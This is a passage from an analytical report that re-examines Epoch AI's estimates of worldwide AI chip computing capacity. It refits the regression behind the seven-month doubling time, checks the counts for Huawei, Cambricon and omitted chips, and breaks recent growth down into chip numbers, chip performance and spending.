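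The specifications are uncertain too. Published speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, probably because Huawei sells several versions. Those for the 910C range from 780 to 800 trillion. Nobody has published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed, as on most chips. A Monte Carlo simulation of both the speeds and the number of chips gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for 2025.

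That interval is too narrow. It excludes both Bernstein's estimate and the Commerce Department's, so it mainly reflects the uncertainty that remains if SemiAnalysis is right. Epoch warns in the January table that its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers are "relatively unprincipled".

The table also doesn't show how Huawei's new capacity grew within each year, because it divides each annual total into four equal quarters. New capacity therefore appears to jump from 45,000 to 132,000 H100e a quarter at the start of 2025 and then stay the same. The real increase was presumably more gradual.

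Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips and has them made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, is a later addition to Epoch's database and is missing from the January table. Unlike Huawei, it is listed on the stock market and publishes the number of chips it sells. Its 2025 total was 117,436, which includes small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. To remove those, Epoch AI uses their revenue:

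- In 2024 Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips. Epoch takes about 25,000 of them to be the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip, which leaves about 13,900 small ones.
- The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan each.
- In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
- Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s for 2025.

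The 2024 figure is the weakest step. Epoch takes Cambricon's reported production, which covers every type of chip, and counts every chip as a Siyuan 590. However, independent estimates of 25,000–26,000 support the figure, as do reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought about 20,000 of the chips. That would be 80% of Epoch's total, close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

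Cambricon adds little to the worldwide total. Epoch counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's chips from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 35,000 H100e, less than 0.2% of the world's capacity. Another published specification, the chip's 16-bit speed, implies about 0.35 H100e per chip if its 8-bit speed is twice as high as its 16-bit speed, but that would add only 12,000 H100e. Cambricon reportedly aims to produce 500,000 chips in 2026. At 0.26 H100e each, they would provide 130,000 H100e, about as much capacity as Huawei sold in one quarter of 2025.

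### The chips left out

Epoch does not count AI chips from several other companies. It judges that these chips together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, on industry estimates and on the supply of AI chip parts. It also argues that an uncounted company as large as AMD would attract more attention.

The judgement can be tested for the end of 2025, when the designers in the database had sold about 20 million H100e. For the omitted chips to reach 10% of the world total, they would have to add up to about 2.2 million H100e. The available evidence suggests much less, even with generous assumptions:

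| Chip | Evidence | Generous estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's MTIA | "hundreds of thousands" in use by March 2026, mostly old versions much slower than an H100 | 225,000 (900,000 chips at a quarter of an H100 each) |
| Intel's Gaudi 3 | sales goal of 200,000–250,000 chips for 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 | 250,000 |
| Groq | expected revenue of $500 million in 2025 | 115,000 (at the v6e's price per H100e) |

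Intel almost certainly sold fewer than this. It missed its $500 million sales goal for Gaudi chips in 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of unsold stock and related inventory.

The three estimates come to about 0.6 million H100e, or 3% of the world total. The other omitted chips would need to add 1.6 million to bring the share to 10%. Those chips include Microsoft's Maia and the products of the American companies Cerebras and SambaNova, for which Epoch found little or no sales data. Epoch's overview does not mention Chinese designers such as Baidu and Alibaba. 1.6 million H100e is more than AMD had sold by September 2025, and more than twice Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch's judgement therefore looks sound for that date, and the true share may well be below 5%.

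As a separate check, Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip production, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The remainder limits how many chips other designers could have produced. The memory limit does not apply to Groq, whose chips don't use high-bandwidth memory.

The omitted chips became more important in 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes rising shipments of custom chips for Meta and OpenAI. Designs other than TPUs brought Broadcom perhaps $2.6 billion in the quarter to early August. At the TPU v7's price per H100e, that would buy roughly 0.5 million H100e, or about 8% of the capacity added worldwide in a quarter. Microsoft's Maia would add to this share, since Microsoft develops it with Marvell, not Broadcom. The omitted chips could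 therefore approach 10% of new sales well before they reach 10% of the installed total, and Epoch's figures would then slightly understate growth.

Epoch counts only chips built for data centres, so its 10% does not cover consumer hardware. The largest group left out is probably Nvidia's gaming GPUs, which many people use to run small AI models at home. Nvidia has earned close to 90% of its recent revenue from data centres, but gaming chips cost much less per operation, so their peak operations could still add noticeably to a worldwide total. However, most of them are used mainly for games, and they lack the memory and fast links that large AI models need.

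## How the seven-month doubling time is calculated

Epoch gets its growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage increases cover equal distances, so a quantity that grows by the same percentage every quarter forms a straight line. Epoch AI calls the method a simple log-linear regression:

ln(H100e sold in quarter t) = a + b × t + error

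Here t is the number of the quarter, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. The fitted line is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Since a year has four quarters, the yearly growth factor is e^(4b), and the doubling time is 3 × ln 2 ÷ b months. Epoch's 3.3-fold yearly growth corresponds to a slope of 0.298, or about 35% more capacity sold each quarter than in the last.

### Refitting the line

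Adding up the central estimates in Epoch's January table gives these quarterly totals, in thousands of H100e:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | 1,547 (incomplete) |

A line fitted to the 15 quarters up to September 2025 has a slope of 0.339. This corresponds to 3.9-fold growth a year and a doubling time of 6.1 months, noticeably shorter than the seven months Epoch published.

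The confidence interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which depends on how far the quarters scatter around the line:

standard error = s ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the quarters from the middle quarter)

The typical size of an error, s, is 0.209 in this refit, so a typical quarter is about 23% above or below the line. The squared distances add up to 280, which gives a standard error of 0.0125. For 15 quarters, a 90% interval extends 1.77 standard errors to either side of the slope, from 0.317 to 0.361. Multiplying these limits by four and taking exponentials gives yearly growth of 3.6-fold to 4.2-fold.

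Epoch's interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold is much wider. It implies a standard error more than twice as large, so the data behind the published line must have been more scattered than the data for these 15 quarters.

Epoch's Nvidia data begin on 31 January 2022, so they don't cover the full first quarter. Scaling that quarter up to three full months lowers the refitted growth rate from 3.9-fold to 3.7-fold.

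### Why Epoch fits sales rather than the total

Epoch's headline is about total capacity, but Epoch has a good reason to fit quarterly sales instead of the running total. The running total starts from zero in 2022 and excludes AI chips acquired earlier, so it greatly overstates early growth. A line fitted to the running total gives 5.1-fold growth a year.

Correcting this requires an estimate of the chips already in use. Epoch's older work on Nvidia implies that the company's chips provided about 330,000 H100e at the end of 2021. Adding that amount to every quarter's running total cuts the fitted growth from 5.1-fold to 3.2-fold. The result is close to Epoch's 3.3, but it depends heavily on a rough estimate of the starting stock, which doesn't affect quarterly sales.

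### The incomplete last quarter

The published growth is slower most likely because the data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete. The table includes Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October and Google's only up to 2 November. It has no figures for AMD but full-quarter estimates for Amazon and Huawei. The resulting total is 60% below the previous quarter's, although sales were almost certainly still rising.

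A point at the end of a line has a large effect on its slope. Including the incomplete quarter lowers growth from 3.9-fold to 3.4-fold and widens the interval to 2.9-fold to 4.0-fold. Leaving out Amazon and Huawei as well lowers that quarter's total to 1.03 million H100e, and the fit then gives 3.3-fold growth with an interval of 2.7-fold to 4.0-fold, which is almost exactly Epoch's published result.

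The match doesn't prove that Epoch AI included a partial quarter, because Epoch revised its TPU model and its Nvidia prices between publishing the estimate and generating the table. The TPU revision alone cannot explain the gap. Dividing TPU capacity in 2024 and 2025 by 1.36 to undo that revision lowers growth for the 15 quarters only from 3.9-fold to 3.8-fold.

Epoch AI's launch announcement gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, which suggests instead that the regression excluded the partial quarter. Without the TPU revision, the table's total is about 15.8 million through September and 17.3 million with the partial quarter. The announced figure fits the September total better, although Epoch could have used different cut-off dates for the total and the regression.

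Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December, so the last quarter added about 4 million. Replacing the partial figure for that quarter in the fit with this one gives growth of roughly 3.7-fold a year.

| Data used in the refit | Yearly growth | 90% interval | Doubling time |
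|---|---|---|---|
| All designers, through Q3 2025 | 3.9-fold | 3.6–4.2 | 6.1 months |
| All designers, with incomplete Q4 2025 | 3.4-fold | 2.9–4.0 | 6.8 months |
| All designers, with 4 million H100e in Q4 2025 | 3.7-fold | 3.4–4.1 | 6.4 months |
| Nvidia and Google, through Q3 2025 | 3.5-fold | 3.3–3.8 | 6.6 months |
| Nvidia alone, through Q3 2025 | 3.3-fold | 3.0–3.6 | 7.0 months |

### Designers that enter in 2024

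The last two rows of the table leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which were added to the data in 2024 and make total sales jump. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because the three companies made up less than 10% of production then.

The 10% figure holds for the running total but not for the quarterly sales in the regression. In the first quarter of 2024, the three companies sold about 232,000 H100e. That was 9% of all the capacity in the database up to then, but 25% of the capacity sold that quarter. Epoch's later correction to Amazon's Trainium2 count lowers the 25% to 22%. Their share of the number of chips was higher, at 32%.

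Leaving out the three companies lowers growth from 3.9-fold to 3.5-fold. This is probably too large a correction, since it also removes any real growth in their share of the market. Filling in the missing years would be better, but nobody has good data for them. The companies certainly had sales in those years. AMD released its MI250X in November 2021, according to You and colleagues, but the table begins only in early 2024, when sales of that chip were already falling.

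If the three companies had made up 10% of sales in every quarter before 2024, the 15 complete quarters would give 3.7-fold growth, compared with 3.5-fold if they had already made up 25%. The effect is moderate, but larger than Epoch suggests.

The late entrants make growth look too fast, and a partial last quarter makes it look too slow. With a full last quarter of 4 million H100e, growth is 3.5-fold if the missing companies had 10% of earlier sales and 3.3-fold if they had 25%. Epoch's figure is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range. If Epoch did include the partial quarter, its estimate is reasonable partly because the two errors offset each other.

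### What the confidence interval leaves out

Epoch calculates its interval only from the scatter of the quarterly totals around the line. The regression treats each total as exact, although the chip counts behind it have wide uncertainty ranges.

Random errors in the counts scatter the quarterly totals around the line, so the standard error already reflects some of them. An error that changes gradually over the years is more serious because it tilts the line without adding scatter. Suppose Epoch's totals were 15% too low at the start of 2022 and drifted to 15% too high by late 2025. True growth of 3.0-fold a year would then look like 3.3-fold, and the regression would not reveal the error. This could happen if Epoch used prices that were too high for old chips and too low for new ones.

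Epoch AI's quarterly series is also smoother than actual sales were, which narrows the interval. Epoch assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, so each calendar quarter for Nvidia blends two fiscal quarters, which evens out sudden changes. Dividing Huawei's yearly totals by four has a similar effect.

A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes constant growth. In the refit to the 15 quarters, sales are below the line from the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, above it for the next eight quarters, and below it again in the middle of 2025. Random errors would rarely produce such long runs. The pattern reflects a surge in 2023, when quarterly sales grew almost sixfold in a year, with slower growth before and after. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in dollar terms that year, and their growth then settled at around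 70% a year.

These runs also make the interval too narrow. The standard formula assumes each quarter's error is independent of the last, but in the refit the errors of neighbouring quarters have a correlation of about 0.54. By a common approximation, the 15 quarters contain about as much information as four or five independent ones. Allowing for this widens the refitted interval from 3.6–4.2 to roughly 3.3–4.6.

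Even a corrected interval would describe the average growth rate since 2022. Someone using it to predict sales would have to assume that surges like the one in 2023 will recur. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is below the bottom of its January interval, so the older interval is a poor guide to future growth. Epoch AI cautioned in May 2026 that there was not enough evidence to draw a stable trendline for overall AI computing capacity, partly because Nvidia's sales jumped in 2023.

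### The February 2025 estimate for Nvidia

Epoch's earlier estimate was much lower. In February 2025, Epoch AI found that the installed capacity of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold. The database of chip sales did not yet exist, so Epoch combined Nvidia's revenue with a list of known AI computing facilities:

1. It counted the chips of each type that entered operation at these facilities each month, and removed those that had been replaced.
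2. It multiplied the chips by their prices, assuming that a chip's price falls by 30% a year after its launch.
3. It compared this spending with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from three months earlier, to allow for the time between sale and operation. The known facilities accounted for only about 20% of the total.
4. It scaled up the chip counts to match the revenue, on the assumption that the unknown facilities used the same mix of chips.
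5. It converted the chips into operations per second and subtracted those likely to have failed, using an average lifespan of five years.
6. It fitted an exponential trend to the running total.

Epoch calculated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, drawing 500 random samples from its list of facilities and repeating the calculation for each one. The growth rate varied little because every sample was scaled to the same revenue.

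Epoch also changed several assumptions one at a time, and growth stayed well below 3.3-fold in every case. Price declines of 10% to 40% a year gave growth of 2.3-fold to 2.4-fold, as did delays of one or six months between sale and operation. Average lifespans of three and nine years both gave 2.3-fold. Removing the largest facility in each quarter raised growth to 2.4-fold, and using yearly instead of quarterly data lowered it to 2.1-fold.

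The different starting dates don't explain the gap either. Refitting the older series from 2022 onwards gives 2.1-fold growth, even slower than the original figure. Nor does the addition of other designers, since the January data for Nvidia alone give 3.3-fold. The main causes are different estimates of Nvidia's early sales and the choice between fitting the running total and fitting sales. The next table separates the two, using refits to Nvidia's data for the same three years, 2022 to 2024:

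| Source of the data | Fit to running total | Fit to quarterly additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 estimate | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| January 2026 table | 2.6-fold | 3.5-fold |

(The running total from the January table includes the 330,000 H100e from before 2022. The additions in the February estimate are net of failed chips.)

Fitting quarterly sales instead of the running total raises estimated growth from 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold with the newer data, but makes little difference with the older data. Quarterly sales respond immediately to a surge like that of 2023, whereas the existing stock slows the growth of the running total.

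The estimates of early sales differ mostly in 2022. In the older series, Nvidia's capacity increases by about 520,000 H100e that year, nearly twice the 269,000 in the January table. Timing explains part of the difference, because the three-month delay moves some sales from 2021 into 2022 and the January table omits most of January. The assumed fall in prices probably explains much of the rest. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, so by mid-2022 the older method valued it at about half its launch price, and the same revenue implied about twice as many chips. The newer method uses reported prices of $10,000–15,000 for that year.

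The two sources nearly agree on how much Nvidia capacity was in operation at the end of 2024. The older estimate is about 3.9 million H100e. In the January table, adding the 330,000 H100e from before 2022 to sales through September 2024, which allows for the same three-month delay, gives about 3.8 million. The newer estimate grows faster because it starts from lower sales in 2022.

The newer sales figures are probably more reliable for this period, because they rely on Nvidia's own statements about which chips it was selling rather than on the mix of chips at a fifth of the world's facilities. The older estimate also left out Google's TPUs, which Epoch thought at the time might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. In the January table, TPU capacity sold by the end of 2024 is only about a fifth of Nvidia's.

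## Why installed capacity and new sales grow at different rates

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. In October it estimated that new capacity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, doubles every nine months. Epoch derived both estimates from quarterly sales. They differ mainly because the January trend starts in 2022 and the October trend starts in 2024, after an exceptional surge.

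When growth in sales slows, total installed capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while. By mid-2026, growth in the total had also slowed, to a doubling about every nine months.

### The October estimate

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published on 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9.1 months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling every 4.6 months. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H100, then new, led it.

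The January table gives similar numbers. Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, and a line fitted to the seven quarters from January 2024 to September 2025 gives growth of 2.7-fold a year. Later data bring this down. Epoch's totals imply sales of about 4.2 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and an average of about 5.8 million in the first two quarters of 2026. With those three quarters added, the fit gives 2.4-fold, close to Epoch's 2.5. (This calculation includes the Trainium2 correction and relies on rounded totals.)

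Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, meaning chance variation around a steady trend could plausibly have produced the same pattern. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that growth was steady, because a real slowdown would be hard to detect in so few quarters.

Epoch also suggests that any further slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. The quarterly data support this idea:

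| Period | Average growth in sales per quarter | Nvidia's main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q3 2024 | 22% | Hopper |
| Q3 2024 to Q1 2025 | 40% | switch from Hopper to Blackwell |
| Q1 to Q3 2025 | 20% | mostly Blackwell |
| Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | about 17% | Blackwell |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is equivalent to 26% a quarter. Sales grew faster than that only while Nvidia was switching to Blackwell. The most recent growth is only slightly slower than in the other two periods without a switch. Nvidia did replace the B200 with the B300 during 2025, but the two chips count the same in H100e.

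Nvidia's compute revenue rose 1.6-fold in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The capacity it sold rose faster because Blackwell chips provide more computing power per dollar than Hopper chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 2.9 times as much capacity as a year earlier.

Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year by the summer of 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia revenue doubles as AI giant lays out next phase*. Yet worldwide sales of capacity in the first half of 2026 were only about 2.1 times what they were a year earlier. Buyers were increasing their spending faster than before, but each dollar bought little more capacity than it had in 2025.

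Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could end the lull. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping it when Epoch published the October estimate. Ynetnews reports that the company expected Rubin to bring in about 20% of its data-centre revenue in its third fiscal quarter (August to October). Blackwell made up about a third of compute revenue in its first quarter of volume sales, so the initial boost from Rubin may be smaller. If sales still grow by less than 26% a quarter once Rubin makes up most of them, the lull will no longer be a good explanation.

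### How much the surge of 2023 adds

The surge, together with a gap in the data, can account for the whole difference between the January and October estimates. In the January table, sales rose 54.5-fold between the second quarter of 2022, the first full quarter in the data, and the third quarter of 2025. That increase is the product of three factors:

- 5.9-fold from the surge between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023.
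- 1.34-fold from the addition of Amazon, AMD and Huawei to the data in early 2024.
- 7.0-fold from the remaining nine quarters, which is about 2.4-fold a year.

Outside the surge, sales growth therefore averaged almost the same rate as Epoch later found for the years since 2024. Sales grew more slowly in 2022, by 27% between the second and fourth quarters, and somewhat faster after 2023.

The 1.34-fold jump is mostly an artefact of those companies' data starting late. The October estimate avoids both this jump and the partial first quarter of 2022, so it is a cleaner measurement than the January estimate, although it covers a shorter period.

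Nvidia's compute revenue, which can be compared across years without converting chips into H100e, also grew more slowly after 2023. It rose 3.4-fold in fiscal 2024, which covers most of calendar 2023, and 2.6-fold in fiscal 2025, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from Nvidia's accounts. The slowdown therefore cannot be just a result of how Epoch counts or weights chips.

### How installed capacity follows sales

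The growth of installed capacity over a year depends on how large the year's sales are compared with the total at the start:

total's growth factor = 1 + (the year's sales ÷ the total at the start of the year)

If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, because it settles at a fixed multiple of sales. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, for instance, the total settles at about 4.9 times the latest quarter's sales.

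After a slowdown, the total's growth rate adjusts gradually. Its yearly growth factor is the current total divided by the total a year ago. Each quarter, the numerator gains the latest quarter's sales, and the denominator gains the sales of the same quarter a year earlier. If sales have grown 2.5-fold between those two quarters, the growth factor moves towards 2.5, but only part of the way, because both totals still include all earlier sales.

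A formula gives the speed of the adjustment. Let G be the total's growth factor in one year, and let g be the factor by which sales rise from that year to the next. Then:

total's growth factor in the next year = g + (G − g) ÷ G

The gap between the two growth rates is divided every year by G, the factor by which installed capacity grows that year. If installed capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, the gap shrinks by about 70% in the first year.

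The January table provides a starting point for an example. In the year to September 2025, sales of 11.6 million H100e raised the total 3.3-fold, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million, while quarterly sales grew only 2.9-fold. The next table shows what would happen if yearly sales then grew 2.5-fold every year:

| Year to September | Sales in the year (H100e) | Total at the end (H100e) | Growth of the total | Doubling time |
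|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (January table) | 11.6 million | 16.5 million | 3.3-fold | 6.9 months |
| 2026 (hypothetical) | 28.9 million | 45.4 million | 2.75-fold | 8.2 months |
| 2027 (hypothetical) | 72 million | 118 million | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| 2028 (hypothetical) | 181 million | 298 million | 2.5-fold | 8.9 months |

The total's doubling time lengthens every year even though sales grow at a constant rate from 2026 onwards. Someone who looked only at the total might think demand for chips was still weakening in 2027, when the total's growth would be slowing only because sales growth had slowed earlier.

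In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing capacity had tripled in 2025, and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. After the Trainium2 correction, companies had sold about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024, including 5.2 million in 2024 itself. Sales 2.7 times as large would add 14 million in 2025, making the total 3.1 times its size at the start of the year. The two growth rates are therefore consistent, and neither is a correction of the other.

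### The effect of counting from zero

Epoch's running total also exaggerates growth in the early years because it starts from zero in 2022. The table below compares it with a total that includes the roughly 330,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2021. The table covers only Nvidia and Google because the other designers' data start too late.

| Year to the end of | Growth of quarterly sales | Growth of the total, counted from 2022 | Growth of the total with older Nvidia chips |
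|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5.9-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
| December 2024 | 2.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
| September 2025 | 3.1-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.1-fold |

Installed capacity grew about 3.1-fold in each of the three periods when older chips are included. Counting only chips sold from 2022 onward makes growth appear to slow sharply after 2023. Installed capacity grew less than sixfold in 2023 despite the surge in sales, because the stock at the end of 2022 was more than twice that year's sales. Sales grew more slowly in 2024, but by then they were so large compared with the stock that installed capacity kept growing at the same rate.

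Capacity that grows 3.1-fold a year doubles every 7.4 months. Epoch's seven-month figure therefore describes the growth of installed capacity from the end of 2022 to September 2025 fairly well, even though Epoch calculated it from sales. The match depends partly on the rough estimate of older chips, which leaves out Google's early TPUs, but this starting stock affects recent growth rates much less than earlier ones. If the older chips provided 660,000 H100e instead, total capacity would have grown only 2.4-fold in 2023, but still about 3.0-fold in the year to September 2025.

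### Installed capacity in mid-2026

Growth in the installed total has since slowed too. Li measured 2.6-fold growth for the year to mid-2026. In the year before, the total in the January table grew 3.5-fold, from 3.6 million to 12.6 million H100e.

This is a larger drop than the October trend alone would produce. Starting from 3.5-fold growth, the formula gives 2.8-fold growth in total capacity if yearly sales rise 2.5-fold. For total capacity to grow 2.6-fold, yearly sales must have risen only about 2.2-fold. Because the published 2.6 is rounded, the sales figure could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.3, and Epoch revised some of its data between the two findings. The calculation still suggests that sales grew more slowly in the latest year than the average rate since 2024, which fits the further slowdown that Epoch could not confirm statistically.

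Retirements and installation delays make little difference to the 2.6-fold figure. Even if operators had scrapped every chip more than three years old, growth over the year would still round to 2.6-fold. If chips had started running one quarter after delivery, running capacity would have grown about 2.8-fold, because the slowdown would reach it a quarter later.

The same lag between sales and totals appears on Epoch's index for agentic inference. Installed agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but the chips sold in the second quarter added only 3.3 times as much of it as those sold a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. This is one reason Epoch expects agentic capacity to grow more slowly. If sales over the whole next year were also 3.3 times as large as in the previous one, the total would grow about 3.6-fold. (The 3.3 here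 has no connection with the January estimate.)

### Using the seven-month figure today

A doubling time of seven months fits 2022 to 2025 reasonably well, but about nine months is a better estimate for late 2026, for both installed and new capacity. Epoch's October trend for new capacity gives 9.1 months, and its latest one-year measurement of installed capacity gives 8.7. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the installed total rose from 20.2 million to about 32 million H100e, a doubling time of 9.2 months.

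The difference is already visible in the data. The corrected total was about 16 million H100e in September 2025. Extending the January trend from there gives about 39 million by the end of June 2026, which is more than a fifth too high.

For installed capacity to double every seven months again, it would have to grow 3.3-fold in the year to mid-2027. Companies would have to sell about 73 million H100e that year, 3.7 times as much as in the year before. Yearly sales rose faster than that in 2023, but only from 0.3 million to 1.3 million H100e. In its May analysis, Epoch AI expected worldwide capacity to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it roughly tripled, and gave a looser range of twofold to threefold. So far, growth is in the middle of that range.

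The doubling time could also turn out to be longer than nine months. If yearly sales keep growing only 2.2-fold, the formula gives total growth of about 2.4-fold in the year to mid-2027, or a doubling every 9.6 months. Strong early sales of Rubin could shorten the doubling time.

The choice of doubling time matters most for long projections. Satariano and colleagues use a nine-month doubling to project that the world will have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in mid-2026. A tenfold increase is a reasonable projection for computing power, even if it isn't for the number of chips. A seven-month doubling would give a nearly twentyfold increase over the same two and a half years.

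## What produces the growth and what limits it

The computing capacity sold in a quarter can be split in two ways:

capacity sold = number of chips × capacity per chip

capacity sold = spending × capacity per dollar

The growth factors in each line multiply to the same total. The first line separates factory output from chip design, and the second separates buyers' budgets from the computing capacity each dollar buys.

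### More chips or faster chips

In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million chips with a combined capacity of 0.83 million H100e. A year later it sold 1.03 million chips with a combined capacity of 2.37 million H100e. At the prices in Epoch AI's January table, the total cost rose from $23.1 billion to $39.5 billion. The next table, recalculated from Epoch's table, applies both splits to Nvidia and Google.

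| Designer, year to Q3 | Capacity sold | Chips | Capacity per chip | Spending | Capacity per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2023 | 4.6-fold | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia, 2024 | 2.4-fold | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 2.9-fold | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Google, 2024 | 3.6-fold | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Google, 2025 | 4.4-fold | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

In the year to late 2024, all the growth in computing capacity from Nvidia chips came from selling more of them. Nvidia had no new generation to sell, and its average chip became slower because the weaker H20 made up a quarter of its sales. The following year, Blackwell replaced Hopper, and all the growth came from higher capacity per chip.

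Google's spending rose by the same factor as spending on Nvidia's chips, but each dollar bought 2.6 times as much capacity as before, because the v6e replaced much slower TPUs. The 2.6 figure depends on Epoch's dates for the switch, which are uncertain. For all five designers together, after the Trainium2 correction, the number of chips grew only by a factor of 1.1 in the year to September 2025, while capacity per chip grew by a factor of about 2.5.

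The split between spending and capacity per dollar is less certain for Nvidia than the table suggests. The January table prices every H100 at $25,000, but Epoch's later work on chip prices uses $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. At those prices, spending on Nvidia's chips rose 1.6-fold and capacity per dollar rose 1.8-fold.

Manufacturing also increased substantially, even though the number of chips Nvidia sold stayed flat. Because each Blackwell chip contains two processor dies, the number of dies Nvidia sold rose from 1.07 million to 1.92 million. The 2.9-fold gain in capacity per chip is the product of three factors: 1.86-fold from more dies per chip, 1.25-fold from faster dies and 1.27-fold from the near disappearance of the H20. Most of the gain therefore came from putting more silicon in each package. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 also contained roughly 1.7 to 2.6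 times as much memory as those sold a year earlier, depending on how many of the Hoppers were H200s.

### Performance per dollar

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold had risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total performance of all the chips sold by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in large numbers count for more.

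Growth varied widely around the average. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

Epoch measured performance here in total processing performance rather than H100e, and total processing performance credits the B300 for its fast 4-bit arithmetic. In H100e, the B300 counts the same as the B200 but costs about $43,000 instead of $37,000, so a dollar spent on it buys 14% less capacity. Repeating Epoch's fit with the B300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the growth in performance per dollar from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower figure is the right one to combine with growth in H100e.

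On that scale, capacity per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly spending on chips grew about 1.8-fold a year, from $22 billion to $60 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore contributed slightly more to the growth in capacity.

Some of the past improvement will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, which leaves little room to reduce precision further. Average performance per dollar could still rise without better chips if buyers moved from Nvidia to cheaper designs. Google's v6e delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025, but only at the price Google pays Broadcom.

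### Where the money comes from

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) found that spending by the same companies, excluding Oracle, rose 84% to more than $210 billion. That total includes leases, which have become a smaller part of Microsoft's spending.

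Epoch's data put worldwide spending on AI chips at about $196 billion in 2025, in the same range as the $220 billion market estimated in TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026). The five hyperscalers' capital spending that year was close to half a trillion dollars, but that also paid for buildings, networks and ordinary servers.

Chip spending can also grow much faster than total capital spending. Microsoft's capital spending rose by about 30% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $45.2 billion, while the share spent on short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from 50% to 75% (聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, 2026). Its spending on those assets therefore nearly doubled.

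Spending has so far kept to its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found growth of about 70% a year since the model's release in 2023. At that rate, the five companies' spending would reach $770 billion in 2026. Epoch noted at the time that companies and analysts expected less. By October, Fitzgerald's four companies alone were planning to spend $720–740 billion.

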